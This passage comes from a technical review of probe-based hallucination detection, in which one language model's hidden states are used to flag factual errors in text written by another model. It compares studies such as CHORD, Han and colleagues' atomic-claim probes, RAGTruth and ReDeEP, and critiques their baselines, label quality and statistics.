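But it's less clear that the signal is factuality. A very precise figure in a passage about an obscure chemist is reasonable to doubt whoever wrote it, and a reader could learn to doubt such figures without knowing anything about the chemist. The experiment has no baseline that uses the wording alone, such as a classifier with little factual knowledge, so it can't show how much of the AUC comes from such cues. The probes probably don't just give higher scores to types of detail that are more often false, as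 citations might be. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to LongFact++, the AUC was broadly similar within each common type of detail, so the probes can tell a false date from a true one.

### Larger readers and larger writers

Probes in larger readers did better on text from every writer, and the probes did worse on text from larger writers, whichever reader they were in.

The first pattern suggests that a larger reader is worth the extra compute, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. LoRA adds larger matrices to a larger model, so a larger reader has more trainable parameters at the same settings. Obeso and colleagues note that this may explain part of the gain. The training data may also have contributed. If the grid used the training sets described for the main experiment, the two Llama readers, one of which was the largest reader, had four times as many long answers to learn from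 as Gemma, Qwen or Mistral.

The linear probes from the main experiment offer a partial control, because they have no added matrices and the probes for both Llama models trained on the same pool of answers from all five writers. When each model read its own answers, the 70-billion-parameter model still scored higher than the smaller one in every test, by 0.013 on LongFact, 0.026 on LongFact++ and 0.017 on HealthBench. Its probe has more weights, since its hidden states contain more numbers. The lead is small, but by the second pattern the larger model's answers should have been harder. Reader size therefore probably helps, but this experiment can't show by how much.

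The same reasoning explains why the self-reading scores don't rise steadily with size. On LongFact, Qwen's LoRA probe scored slightly higher than Mistral's (0.895 against 0.889), though Mistral is more than three times as large. When a model reads its own text, a larger reader also means a larger writer, and the larger writer lowers the score while the larger reader raises it. Self-reading scores alone would therefore underestimate the value of a large reader for a fixed set of answers.

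The researchers suggest that the second pattern arises because a larger writer states correct facts that a smaller reader never learned. The reader can't tell these from inventions, so it gives them high scores. If so, this would be a problem for surrogates, because the closed models that people want to check are usually larger than any convenient reader. But the explanation doesn't fit every case. The largest reader also did worse on its own text than on text by smaller models, which points to other causes, such as subtler errors or noisier labels.

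The largest writer in the grid has 70 billion parameters, and the grid's strongest models are well behind current closed models. The AUC stays within 0.04 across this range, but that is weak evidence of what it would be for writers far outside it.

### Using another model's answers for training

The researchers also varied the probe's training text. They trained one probe in Mistral Small on Mistral's own answers and another on answers by Llama 3.1 8B, then tested both on text from different models. Their AUCs differed by at most 0.02.

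If a reader's probe can be trained on any model's text, someone who wants to check a closed model can start with the labelled answers that Obeso and colleagues have published, without buying and labelling thousands of new ones. Labelling is the expensive step because a strong model must look up every detail in each answer, while computing hidden states for text that already has labels takes a single pass. The test covers only one reader and one foreign source of training text, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The main experiment adds some support, since the probes for the two Llama models were trained on answers from all five writers and did well.

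### How far the labels can be trusted

All these scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A person independently checked a sample of 50 spans by searching the web and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. For a larger test, the researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and plant false dates, numbers and attributions in them. The labelling procedure caught 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 80.6%. It also labelled 15.8% of the details from unaltered passages as fabricated.

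Claude correctly labeled every span it marked that contained a planted error, so the only planted errors it missed were ones it hadn't marked. Training treats these missed errors as correct text, but gives them a tenth of the weight of a marked span, which limits the damage. Testing leaves them out, because the AUC covers only marked spans. The scores therefore measure how well a probe ranks the details Claude chose to check, which may not include everything a user cares about.

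False alarms have a larger effect on the AUC. Suppose a test set has 1,000 marked spans, of which 300 are false. If Claude labels all 300 correctly but also labels 15.8% of the 700 true spans as fabricated, 411 spans count as fabricated, 111 of them wrongly. A perfect detector, which gives every false span a higher score than every true one, would rank the 300 false spans correctly but do no better than chance at separating the 111 mislabelled spans from the other true spans. Its measured AUC would be (300 + 55.5)/411, or about 0.86.

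The LoRA probe in Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.905 on LongFact, higher than this perfect detector. One possible explanation is that more than 30% of spans are false; at 40%, the perfect detector would reach about 0.90. Another is that Claude raises fewer false alarms on the real answers than on the test passages, though the researchers expect Wikipedia material to be easier to check. A third is that the false alarms aren't random and the probe has learned to predict them. This seems likely to explain at least some of the gap, because Claude was instructed to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it couldn't confirm them. A probe trained on such labels will partly learn which claims are hard to look up.

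A tendency to doubt obscure details would carry over easily from one writer to another, so it may also explain some of the agreement in the grid. The tendency has some use, since a detail that nobody can confirm deserves a second look. But it would often raise false alarms with a writer that gets many obscure facts right.

The best probes catch about 70% of the fabricated spans in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this detection rate too low for high-stakes applications. A later section works out what these rates mean for a single document.

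### Changing the writer and moving the probe

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict the grid. It reports that classifiers trained on one model's hidden states and applied to another's had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. This was true for all five pairs of models tested, including Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B, which belong to the same family.

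In the grid, a model such as Llama 3.1 8B reads Qwen's text, and the probe still receives Llama's hidden states. In the other experiment, Qwen writes an answer, and a probe trained on Llama's hidden states receives Qwen's hidden states instead. The table compares the three arrangements. The studies used different tasks and different versions of Qwen, so only the large gap between the last two rows is meaningful.

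| Arrangement | Writer of the text | Source of the hidden states | Model the probe trained on | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reading | Llama | Llama | Llama | about 0.89 |
| Changing the writer | Qwen | Llama | Llama | typically within 0.02–0.04 of self-reading |
| Moving the probe | Qwen | Qwen | Llama | about 0.5 |

A probe's weights don't carry over to another model, because the numbers in its hidden states have different meanings. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers. In the first model, sound tokens have the state (0, 0) and fabricated ones (2, 0), so a probe with the weights (1, 0) separates them by giving them scores of 0 and 2. In the second model, sound tokens also have (0, 0), but fabricated ones have (0, 2). This model represents the difference just as clearly, but the old weights give both kinds of token a score of 0. Using the probe with the same reader avoids this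 problem, because a new writer changes the text but not the network that processes it. The new text can still be harder to classify, as text from larger writers was.

Other results from Deng and colleagues support this explanation. Hidden states in different models often have different lengths, and the researchers matched them by spreading zeros through the shorter ones, which might have scrambled the signal. But they also ran a pilot on three models whose hidden states already had the same length. Three standard types of probe worked well on the model they were trained on but dropped to nearly chance on the other two. In another test, the researchers kept the same model but trained the probes on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. Ordinary probes scored 0.637 to 0.680, which is modest but well above chance. The two tests used different training sets, so the comparison isn't exact.

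The models' hidden states group examples in somewhat similar ways, even though a probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another. The researchers took 5,000 examples and found the ten nearest neighbours of each, first using one model's hidden states and then using another's. Between 3% and 11% of the neighbours were the same, compared with the 0.2% expected by chance.

To use what the models have in common, *CHORD* relies more on how hidden states relate to one another, such as the distance between two tokens' states, than on the individual numbers in them. If one model's states were a rotated copy of another's, the numbers would change but the distances would stay the same. With a simple feature based on the distances between tokens, the AUC on a new model rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. A version that also compared layers and parts of the hidden state reached 0.69 to 0.73.

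It is a little puzzling that the simple version works at all. The classifier receives an average of the hidden states weighted by the distances, not the distances themselves, and this average is still expressed in each model's own numbers. By the argument above, it should transfer about as badly as an ordinary average, and the paper doesn't really explain why it does better. The exact figures deserve some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

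The full system takes the hidden states of three tokens near the end of the answer at three middle layers and divides each state into 64 blocks, giving 576 pieces. A small attention network learns how each piece relates to every other. During training, the researchers repeatedly set aside one of the available models and rewarded changes that also helped on that model. For the final test, they left out an entire family, such as all the Llama models. The average AUC over eight target models and seven benchmarks was 0.804. The best alternative, which has the model reconstruct the question from its answer and compares it with the original, reached 0.715, and ordinary probes scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

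This doesn't work on closed models, because the system needs the hidden states of the model under test. It could be useful to someone who runs many open models and doesn't want to label data for each. The obvious alternative, though, is to pick one reader, train one probe and run every model's answers through it, as in the grid. None of the ten methods that Deng and colleagues use for comparison does this. We can't tell from the published numbers which approach is better, because *CHORD* scores whole answers to questions, mathematics problems and coding tasks and counts an admission of ignorance as truthful, while the grid scores single details in long texts.

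If the owner of a surrogate detector replaces the reader with a newer model, the old probe's weights will be useless. The labels describe the text, so the owner can reuse them by running the same labelled answers through the new reader and training a new probe on its hidden states.

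## A small model reading the claims of a much larger one

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested models with as few as 3 billion parameters on detecting hallucinations in text from models with as many as 405 billion. They first break each answer into short statements, called atomic claims, and score each one separately, whereas Obeso and colleagues score a name or date where it appears in the answer.

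### From an answer to separate claims

The method uses models in three roles. The writer produces an answer. An auxiliary model, GPT-4o-mini in these experiments, splits the answer into claims, rewords them so that each makes sense alone, and records which stretch of the answer each claim came from. The reader, which Han and colleagues call the encoder, then processes one claim at a time, without the question or the rest of the answer. The reader can be the same model as the writer or a smaller one.

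The probe takes the reader's hidden state at a single token of the claim. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the last token gave an AUC of 0.797 on validation data, the second-to-last 0.771 and the first only 0.551. At the first token, the reader has processed little more than the start of a name.

The simpler of the two probes is a linear one, trained to minimise

(1/|C|) Σ_c BCE(y_c, p_c) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

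C is the set of training claims, and y_c is 1 if a fact-checker supports claim c and 0 if it doesn't. A high score p_c therefore means the claim is probably true, the reverse of the scores in earlier sections. The second term penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the hidden state. The other probe, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, did only slightly better.

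The sentence below is adapted from an example by Shin (2026), in seminar slides with the same title as the paper:

"Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1904 and later became the first woman to fly alone across the Atlantic."

The auxiliary model might produce three claims. The scores are invented.

| Claim given to the reader | Words it covers in the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie | 0.94 |
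| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1904. | won a Nobel Prize in 1904 | 0.41 |
| Marie Curie was the first woman to fly alone across the Atlantic. | became the first woman to fly alone across the Atlantic | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the second and third claims. The third illustrates why splitting the text into claims helps. The flight took place, but the pilot was Amelia Earhart, so the error is in the link between pilot and flight rather than in any single word. Splitting gives the small model a complete statement that is either true or false, and the probe always reads the model's state at the same point, the end of a sentence.

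In the second claim, only the year is wrong, since Curie won her prizes in 1903 and 1911, but the detector highlights six words and can't identify which one is the error. The spans also can't overlap. All three claims are about Marie Curie, but only the first claim's span includes her name, because the rule assigns shared tokens to whichever claim comes first.

Context is harder to preserve. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) used claims that hadn't been reworded and had to discard many of them. From an answer about the musician Moby, they dropped "He rose to international fame" because it doesn't name the person, and a claim about the release year of the album *Play* because it doesn't name the artist. Their filter removed 55% of one set of claims from long answers. Han and colleagues have the auxiliary model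 put the missing names back. But if it attaches a pronoun to the wrong person, the reader judges a statement that the writer never made. The reader also can't use one claim to judge another, even though an answer that confuses two people with the same name will probably get several facts wrong.

Extracting the claims also requires an extra model call. The auxiliary model turns the 23-word Curie sentence into three claims totaling 26 words. In the test data, a biography of at most 512 tokens yielded between 46 and 71 claims on average, depending on the writer, and the reader has to process each claim separately.

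### Training on many topics, testing on biographies

The training claims came from answers to LongFact questions on 25 to 75 topics, and the test claims came from each writer's biographies of 30 people. Han and colleagues labeled the claims with automatic fact-checkers, which searched the web for the LongFact claims and Wikipedia for the biographies. They measured the cost of web checking at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, so labeling the 3,374 training claims for the Llama 3.1 8B probe would cost about $22.

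Probes score lower when they are tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on. In one comparison, the 8B model's probe had an AUC of 0.800 on claims from the same source as its training data and 0.750 on biographies. When the researchers trained on biographies and tested on LongFact instead, the AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.711. A probe trained only on biographies seems to learn a good deal that doesn't apply to other subjects.

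Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common methods of probing for truth give no reliable measure that transfers between settings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a less pessimistic account, in which hidden states contain both general signals of truth and signals specific to one kind of material, and training on several kinds together recovers the general ones. Anyone building a surrogate detector should therefore train it on varied claims, whatever the size of the model that reads them.

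### How far a small reader falls behind

Han and colleagues trained each probe on one Llama model's hidden states for that model's own claims. They then gave the smaller models claims written by larger ones. The table shows the AUC for every pair of Llama models they report, and also includes claims written by GPT-4o-mini. The 3-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.2 and the others are Llama 3.1.

| Reader | 3B's claims | 8B's claims | 70B's claims | 405B's claims | GPT-4o-mini's claims |
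|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| Llama 8B | – | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.653 |
| Llama 70B | – | – | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.691 |
| Llama 405B | – | – | – | 0.758 | 0.708 |

On the 70B model's claims, the 3B reader scored 0.036 lower than the 70B model itself, and the 8B reader scored 0.025 lower. On the 405B model's claims, the 3B reader scored 0.058 lower than the 405B model itself, but the 70B reader and the 8B reader, which is about one-fiftieth the writer's size, both scored slightly higher.

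That lead of 0.009 means little, because the margins of error are about ±0.01 and the paper gives the 8B model's score on its own claims as 0.736 in one table and 0.741 in another. Claims about the same person also tend to be right or wrong together, so some 2,000 claims about 30 people are weaker evidence than the same number of independent claims would be. The 3B reader's shortfall is larger than this noise and grows with the size of the writer. The 8B and 70B readers don't show this pattern, since both did best on claims by the largest writer.

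Treating the writer's score as the standard has a more basic problem. Here the 405B model reads its own claims after GPT-4o-mini has reworded them and taken them out of the answer, so its hidden states differ from the ones it had while writing. Every reader in the table works from the same reworded text, so the comparison shows what a larger reader adds, but not how much the writer's original hidden states would have added. The rewording also makes this test easier in one respect than the grid in the previous section. It removes much of each writer's style, so a probe that moves from one writer to another has less unfamiliar wording to deal with.

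### Claims by closed models

In the last column of the table, GPT-4o-mini wrote the biographies and split them into claims, but all the hidden states came from the Llama models. None of the probes had been trained on GPT-4o-mini's claims. Each Llama model's AUC was 0.05 to 0.10 lower on these claims than on its own. We can't tell how much of the drop comes from using a different model's hidden states, because GPT-4o-mini's own aren't available for comparison. Its errors may also be harder to detect. But the drop is a reason not to assume that results within the Llama family carry over to text from a closed model, since related models may share much of their knowledge and many of their errors.

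Larger reader models did better on GPT-4o-mini's claims, but not on biographies that three older closed models had written and people had labelled by hand for an earlier study.

| Reader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.551 |

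The 70B reader scored below the 8B reader on all three, and below the 3B reader on two. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that small readers are good enough, but don't explain why the 70B model did worse. Its probe may have overfit, because the 70B model's hidden states are twice as long as the 8B model's and the probe had only about a quarter more training claims. The low scores for PerplexityAI may be due to its web search, since an error copied from a web page may not look like one a model made up.

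As in the grid, only the writer changed in this experiment, so it does not test whether GPT-4o-mini's hidden states resemble Llama's. The results therefore support a narrower claim than Han and colleagues' conclusion that language models encode "fairly universal representations of factuality".

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested small readers on separate claims, with less encouraging results. Their probe weighs all the tokens of a claim and combines the scores from the middle third of the reader's layers. They trained it on short claims by Llama 3.1 8B and used the same model as the reader. It had an AUC of 0.735 on claims from Llama's own long answers and 0.664 on claims by Mistral 7B. The two sets cover different subjects, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of changing the writer. But on the Mistral claims, asking Llama whether each claim was true, with ten worked examples in the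 prompt, gave an AUC of 0.728. Obeso and colleagues had much less success with direct questions about sentences in long answers, perhaps because a claim is easier for a model to judge once it has been isolated.

GPT-4.1, asked the same way and given no documents, scored 0.870 on the Mistral claims and 0.818 on the Llama ones. A stronger model could therefore judge much better from the claims alone, so the small reader missed much of the usable information in them.

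### A hundred times fewer operations than what?

According to its abstract, the paper's method performs competitively with up to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than a graph-based method. The graph-based method samples ten more answers from the writer, splits them all into claims and links each claim to the answers that support it. Claims that are central to the graph count as more reliable. For k extra answers, the computation grows roughly with k(k + 1), which is 110 for ten answers and 30 for five. Han and colleagues report about the same accuracy as the graph-based method.

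The figure is for Llama 3.1 405B, apparently reading its own claims, so none of it comes from using a smaller reader. An 8B reader would reduce the compute for the reading step by about another factor of fifty, because the compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Both methods also need compute to split the answer into claims. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so an outsider couldn't count its operations exactly.

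For someone checking a closed model, the more useful saving is not having to buy extra answers. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that their probe took 0.06 seconds per claim, while searching the web and then asking the model took 0.95 seconds. The probe's time excludes splitting the text into claims, which a live system would have to wait for.

### Size and knowledge change together

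The experiments don't separate the effect of a reader model's factual knowledge from other effects of its size. A larger Llama model probably stores more facts, but it also has longer hidden states and may represent the meaning of a sentence better. The amount of training data also varied, from 1,531 claims for the 3B model to 4,469 for the 405B model. On GPT-4o-mini's claims, where every reader got the same text, the AUC was 0.083 higher for the 405B model than for the 3B model, and any of these differences could have contributed.

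Size alone doesn't determine how well a model detects hallucinations. Gemma 2 9B is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 8B but scored about 0.08 to 0.12 lower on claims from the three older closed systems. Gemma had fewer than half as many training claims, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same number as Gemma and scored at least 0.07 higher on each system.

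*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead trains the small reader to imitate the output of the writer, a closed model. The reader then reproduces the writer's answer, and the reader's own uncertainty serves as the estimate of the writer's. The paper reports reliable estimates from a reader 1% of the writer's size. Such a reader could learn when the writer tends to be unsure, but it is probably too small to store all the facts the writer has learned. Measuring how much the missing facts matter would require readers of the same size and design, trained on the same labelled claims, that differ only in the facts they have learned.

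## Readers that are given the source documents

Many systems search for documents before they answer a question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An outside reader that receives the same documents can check the answer without having learned the facts, as long as its hidden states reflect mismatches between the documents and the answer.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) gives an example about pregnancy scans. The source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A model could detect this error without medical knowledge, because the source gives both ranges and the answer uses the wrong one for the best pictures.

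An ordinary text classifier can compare the document and the answer without using hidden states, and it works just as well when the writer is a closed model. A surrogate reader is therefore worth using only if it does better than these classifiers.

### RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains 17,790 answers to 2,965 prompts. About a third of the prompts are everyday questions with three retrieved passages. Another third ask for a description of a restaurant or bar, based on a table of its attributes and some customer reviews, and the rest ask for a summary of a news story. Six models answered every prompt: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. All six are from 2023, but researchers still use the collection, most recently in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

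Two people independently marked the unsupported words in each answer. They agreed on whether the answer contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time and on the exact spans 78.8% of the time. A third person reviewed the larger disagreements. True details that the source doesn't mention also count as hallucinations, but they carry an extra tag so that users with a looser standard can exclude them.

The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucination, calculated from the counts that Niu and colleagues report.

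| Writer | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |

The two closed models wrote only 807 of the 7,664 answers that contain hallucinations. GPT-4 wrote 450 of the answers in the test set, and 9.3% of those contain hallucinations, so even a separate score for GPT-4 would depend on about 42 bad answers.

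The large differences between cells also make it risky to pool all the answers. A detector that ignored the source and simply gave each answer the rate from its cell in the table would have an AUC of 0.84 over the whole collection. It would still reach 0.68 if it used only the rate for the task. Real detectors aren't told who wrote an answer, but a table of restaurant attributes is easy to tell from a news story, and GPT-4 probably has a recognisable style too. A classifier trained on RAGTruth could therefore score well largely by recognising the task and the writer. Ruling this out would require separate results for each writer and task.

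### Eighteen signals from seven small readers

Singh and colleagues fed the source, question and answer through seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They computed eighteen kinds of summary signal from a single pass, rather than training a probe on the full hidden states. Most of the signals were designed to measure how much the reader's computation draws on the source.

The largest group of signals comes from attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it. For every head, the system calculates how much weight the answer's tokens place on the source. It also calculates the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention.

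Another signal is the size of the vector that each feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. A large vector might therefore mean that the reader is relying on stored facts rather than on the source.

The system also computes a grounding score for each answer token i:

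τ_i = (1 / LH) Σ_l Σ_h Σ_t α(l, h, i, t)

Here α(l, h, i, t) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to source token t when it processes answer token i. L is the number of layers and H the number of heads per layer, so τ_i is the average share of attention that goes to the source. If there were only two heads, and one gave 60% of its weight to the source and the other 20%, the token's score would be 0.4. The classifier receives the lowest score in the answer, the variance of the scores, and their slope across the answer.

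The remaining signals include how much the hidden state grows from layer to layer, how low a probability the reader assigns to the answer, and the share of words that the answer and source have in common. Four standard classifiers each make a prediction from all the signals, and a fifth model combines the four predictions. The best version was trained on 10,563 RAGTruth answers.

The paper gives conflicting reasons for using entropy as a signal. It first explains that faithful reading spreads attention widely over the source, which means high entropy, but for a combined signal it treats low entropy as a sign of firm grounding. The classifiers learn from labels whether high or low entropy indicates hallucination, so this inconsistency needn't hurt accuracy, but it weakens the claim that the signals reflect a known mechanism. The paper also reports that source attention and entropy account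 for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the classifiers. This is unsurprising, because both are measured for every attention head and together they make up about 85% to 96% of the features.

The next table shows the AUC for whole RAGTruth answers and the balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark the system was not trained on. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

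| Reader | RAGTruth, AUC | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.825 | 0.678 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.819 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.814 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 0.671 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.686 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.837 | 0.699 |

### Why the size curve is so flat

The largest reader has eighteen times as many parameters as the smallest, but its AUC is only 0.012 higher. Singh and colleagues conclude that task difficulty and signal quality, not reader size, limit performance. They also emphasise that the 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion-parameter one.

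The second finding is well within the margin of error. The experiment used 15,090 RAGTruth answers and kept 15%, or about 2,260, for testing. With an AUC of 0.82 and the usual share of hallucinations, the standard error is about 0.009. The gap between the two Llamas is 0.005 in the table above and 0.003 in another table in the paper. Both readers scored the same answers, which reduces the error in the difference, but their errors would have to be almost identical for such a small gap to be statistically significant. On LLM-AggreFact the order reverses, with 0.686 for the larger Llama and 0.671 for the smaller. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger reader did better in both tests.

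The similarity of the overall results is more interesting, but the seven systems share inputs that depend little or not at all on the reader. One of the eighteen signals is the output of HHEM-2.1, a separate text classifier made by Vectara to score whether an answer agrees with its source. All seven systems receive this score, and the paper doesn't report results without it. The length ratio and the word overlap also depend very little on which model does the reading. If these shared inputs account for much of the systems' performance, the results will be similar whatever the reader contributes.

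Singh and colleagues also cut source documents off after 1,200 characters in training, which is about 200 words. The average article in RAGTruth's larger set of news stories has about 650 words. If they cut the test documents in the same way, as seems likely, readers of any size were missing most of the text they needed to check summaries of those articles. An AUC above 0.81 under these conditions suggests that the classifiers relied partly on cues such as the task, the writer's style or the length of the answer.

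The paper has a table with separate results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the other four writers, but the groups in it don't correspond to the real writers. According to the limitations section, the processed data had no writer labels, so the researchers split the test set into six "synthetic groupings" of 377 rows. The table therefore can't show how well the method works on GPT-4's answers, or provide evidence against a shortcut based on the writer. The best two readers have AUCs between 0.814 and 0.849 across the groups, which is no more variation than we would expect from random samples of this size, where the standard error is about 0.023.

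The way Singh and colleagues split the data may have raised the scores further. According to *LUMINA* (2025), RAGTruth has 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers, so they apparently split the training set again and left the official test set unused. Each prompt has six answers, and their paper doesn't mention keeping them together. Answers to the same prompt may therefore have ended up in both training and testing, so the classifier could have learned which sources tend to cause mistakes.

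### The comparison with ReDeEP

The paper's main claim of success is that all seven readers beat an earlier detector with access to the writer's internals. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built this detector for self-reading. It computes two scores for each token of the answer. The external context score E takes the source tokens that an attention head weights most heavily, averages their final hidden states, and measures how similar this average is to the answer token's own state. The parametric knowledge score P measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. The detector adds up the scores over selected heads and layers:

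score = α Σ P − β Σ E

The constants α and β are positive, so an answer gets a higher hallucination score when the feed-forward layers contribute a lot and the attended source tokens have little in common with the answer. The table shows RAGTruth results for two versions of the method, one that works on single tokens and one that works on longer chunks of text. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold.

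| Model | Version | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Tokens | 0.733 | 0.699 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chunks | 0.746 | 0.719 |
| Llama 2 13B | Tokens | 0.818 | 0.749 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chunks | 0.824 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3 8B | Tokens | 0.752 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chunks | 0.729 | 0.695 |

Singh and colleagues report a baseline AUC of 0.733 and F1 of 0.713 for tokens, and 0.746 and 0.695 for chunks. Each pair combines an AUC from Llama 2 7B with an F1 from Llama 3 8B. The baseline leaves out the better results for Llama 2 13B. Compared with those results, the best outside reader's AUC is 0.013 higher and its F1 is about 0.04 lower.

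The comparison would be unfair even with a correct baseline, because Sun and colleagues tested each model on its own answers, while the outside readers were tested on a mix of answers from all six writers, whose hallucination rates range from 14% to 66%. On Llama 2 7B's answers, a detector that used only the task would have an AUC of about 0.69. On the mixed set, one that used only the task and the writer would reach 0.84. A detector can therefore score higher on the mixed set without checking any answers, and the difference of about 0.15 is larger than the claimed improvement of 0.07 to 0.10.

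F1 has a similar problem because it depends on how common hallucinations are. In the official test set, 51.8% of Llama 2 7B's answers contain one, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.68, compared with about 0.60 on the mixed set. Llama 3 8B isn't one of RAGTruth's six writers. Sun and colleagues added its answers later and hired their own annotators to label them. The comparison therefore can't show whether an outside reader beats the writer's own internals. A proper test would use the same answers for both.

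Sun and colleagues also checked whether the source passage that received the most attention in Llama 2 7B's hallucinated answers was the one that revealed the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o, so the model had usually attended to the right passage but failed to use it. In the ultrasound example, a head could give most of its weight to the sentence about the best pictures while the model writes the wrong weeks. This matters for any detector based on attention, because the amount of attention on the source measures where information could have come from, not whether the answer agrees with the source.

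### The comparison with text classifiers

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labeled datasets of claims and documents. Recent models generated most of the claims. The paper also introduced MiniCheck-FT5, a small text classifier with 770 million parameters that predicts whether a document supports a given sentence.

Most of the work on the classifier went into its training data. For one kind of example, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim and wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined, then turned the sentences into a document. A second document left out one of the sentences, so it no longer fully supported the claim. The classifier had to learn to check every part of a claim and to combine information from different sentences. It was trained on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an older collection of sentence pairs for judging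 whether one text follows from another.

Singh and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 75.0% for MiniCheck-FT5, 5.1 to 7.9 points above their seven readers. Their system scored lower even though it was trained on similar data, including about 7,000 examples from the same synthetic collection and 20,000 from ANLI. It also uses another text classifier's output as an input, and several of its readers are much larger than MiniCheck-FT5. On unfamiliar data, then, the internal signals didn't make up for whatever the dedicated classifier does better.

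The researchers blame the cut at 1,200 characters, because the documents in LLM-AggreFact average around 3,000. This is plausible. For each reader, between six and nine signals changed direction on the new data, so values that had indicated a hallucination now indicated a sound answer. Word overlap, for instance, naturally falls when the source is longer. The researchers expect training on longer documents to reduce the gap to between one and three points, with the text classifier still ahead, but they haven't yet shown this.

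In the RAGTruth paper, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to take a source and an answer and write out the hallucinated spans. It detected answers containing hallucinations with an F1 of 0.787, compared with 0.634 for GPT-4-turbo when they prompted it to find the errors. The best of the seven outside readers scored 0.717, but on different test answers, so the comparison is rough. Still, these results don't suggest that attention statistics from a small reader work better than training an open model to check answers directly.

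### Reading the answer with and without the documents

CORTEX, the method by Furumai and colleagues that reads each answer with and without the documents, uses the hidden states more directly. The answer consists of the same tokens both times, so the detector can subtract one hidden state of each token i from the other:

Δh_i = h_i(with documents) − h_i(without documents)

The idea is that the documents should have a larger, or at least more consistent, effect on the state of a supported token than on that of an invented one. The method uses the final-layer state.

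Some tokens depend on the documents only through earlier parts of the answer. If the answer first takes a date from the source and then draws a conclusion from it, the words of the conclusion may have little direct connection to the documents. To account for this, the method estimates how much of a token's change could have arrived through earlier answer tokens, and subtracts it:

m_i = Σ_{j<i} a_ij Δh_j

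c_i = Δh_i − m_i

The weight a_ij is the attention from token i to the earlier answer token j when the documents are present. A small neural network takes Δh_i and c_i and produces a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the source says that a clinic closed in 2019 but doesn't mention a flood, and the answer is "The clinic closed in 2019 after a flood." For simplicity, each hidden state has two numbers, only "2019" and "flood" matter, and half of the attention from "flood" goes to "2019". The numbers are invented.

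| | "2019" | "flood" |
|---|---|---|
| State with documents | (5, 1) | (2.2, 3) |
| State without documents | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Change, Δh | (4, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Estimated effect of earlier tokens, m | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Remainder, c | (4, 0) | (−1.8, 0) |

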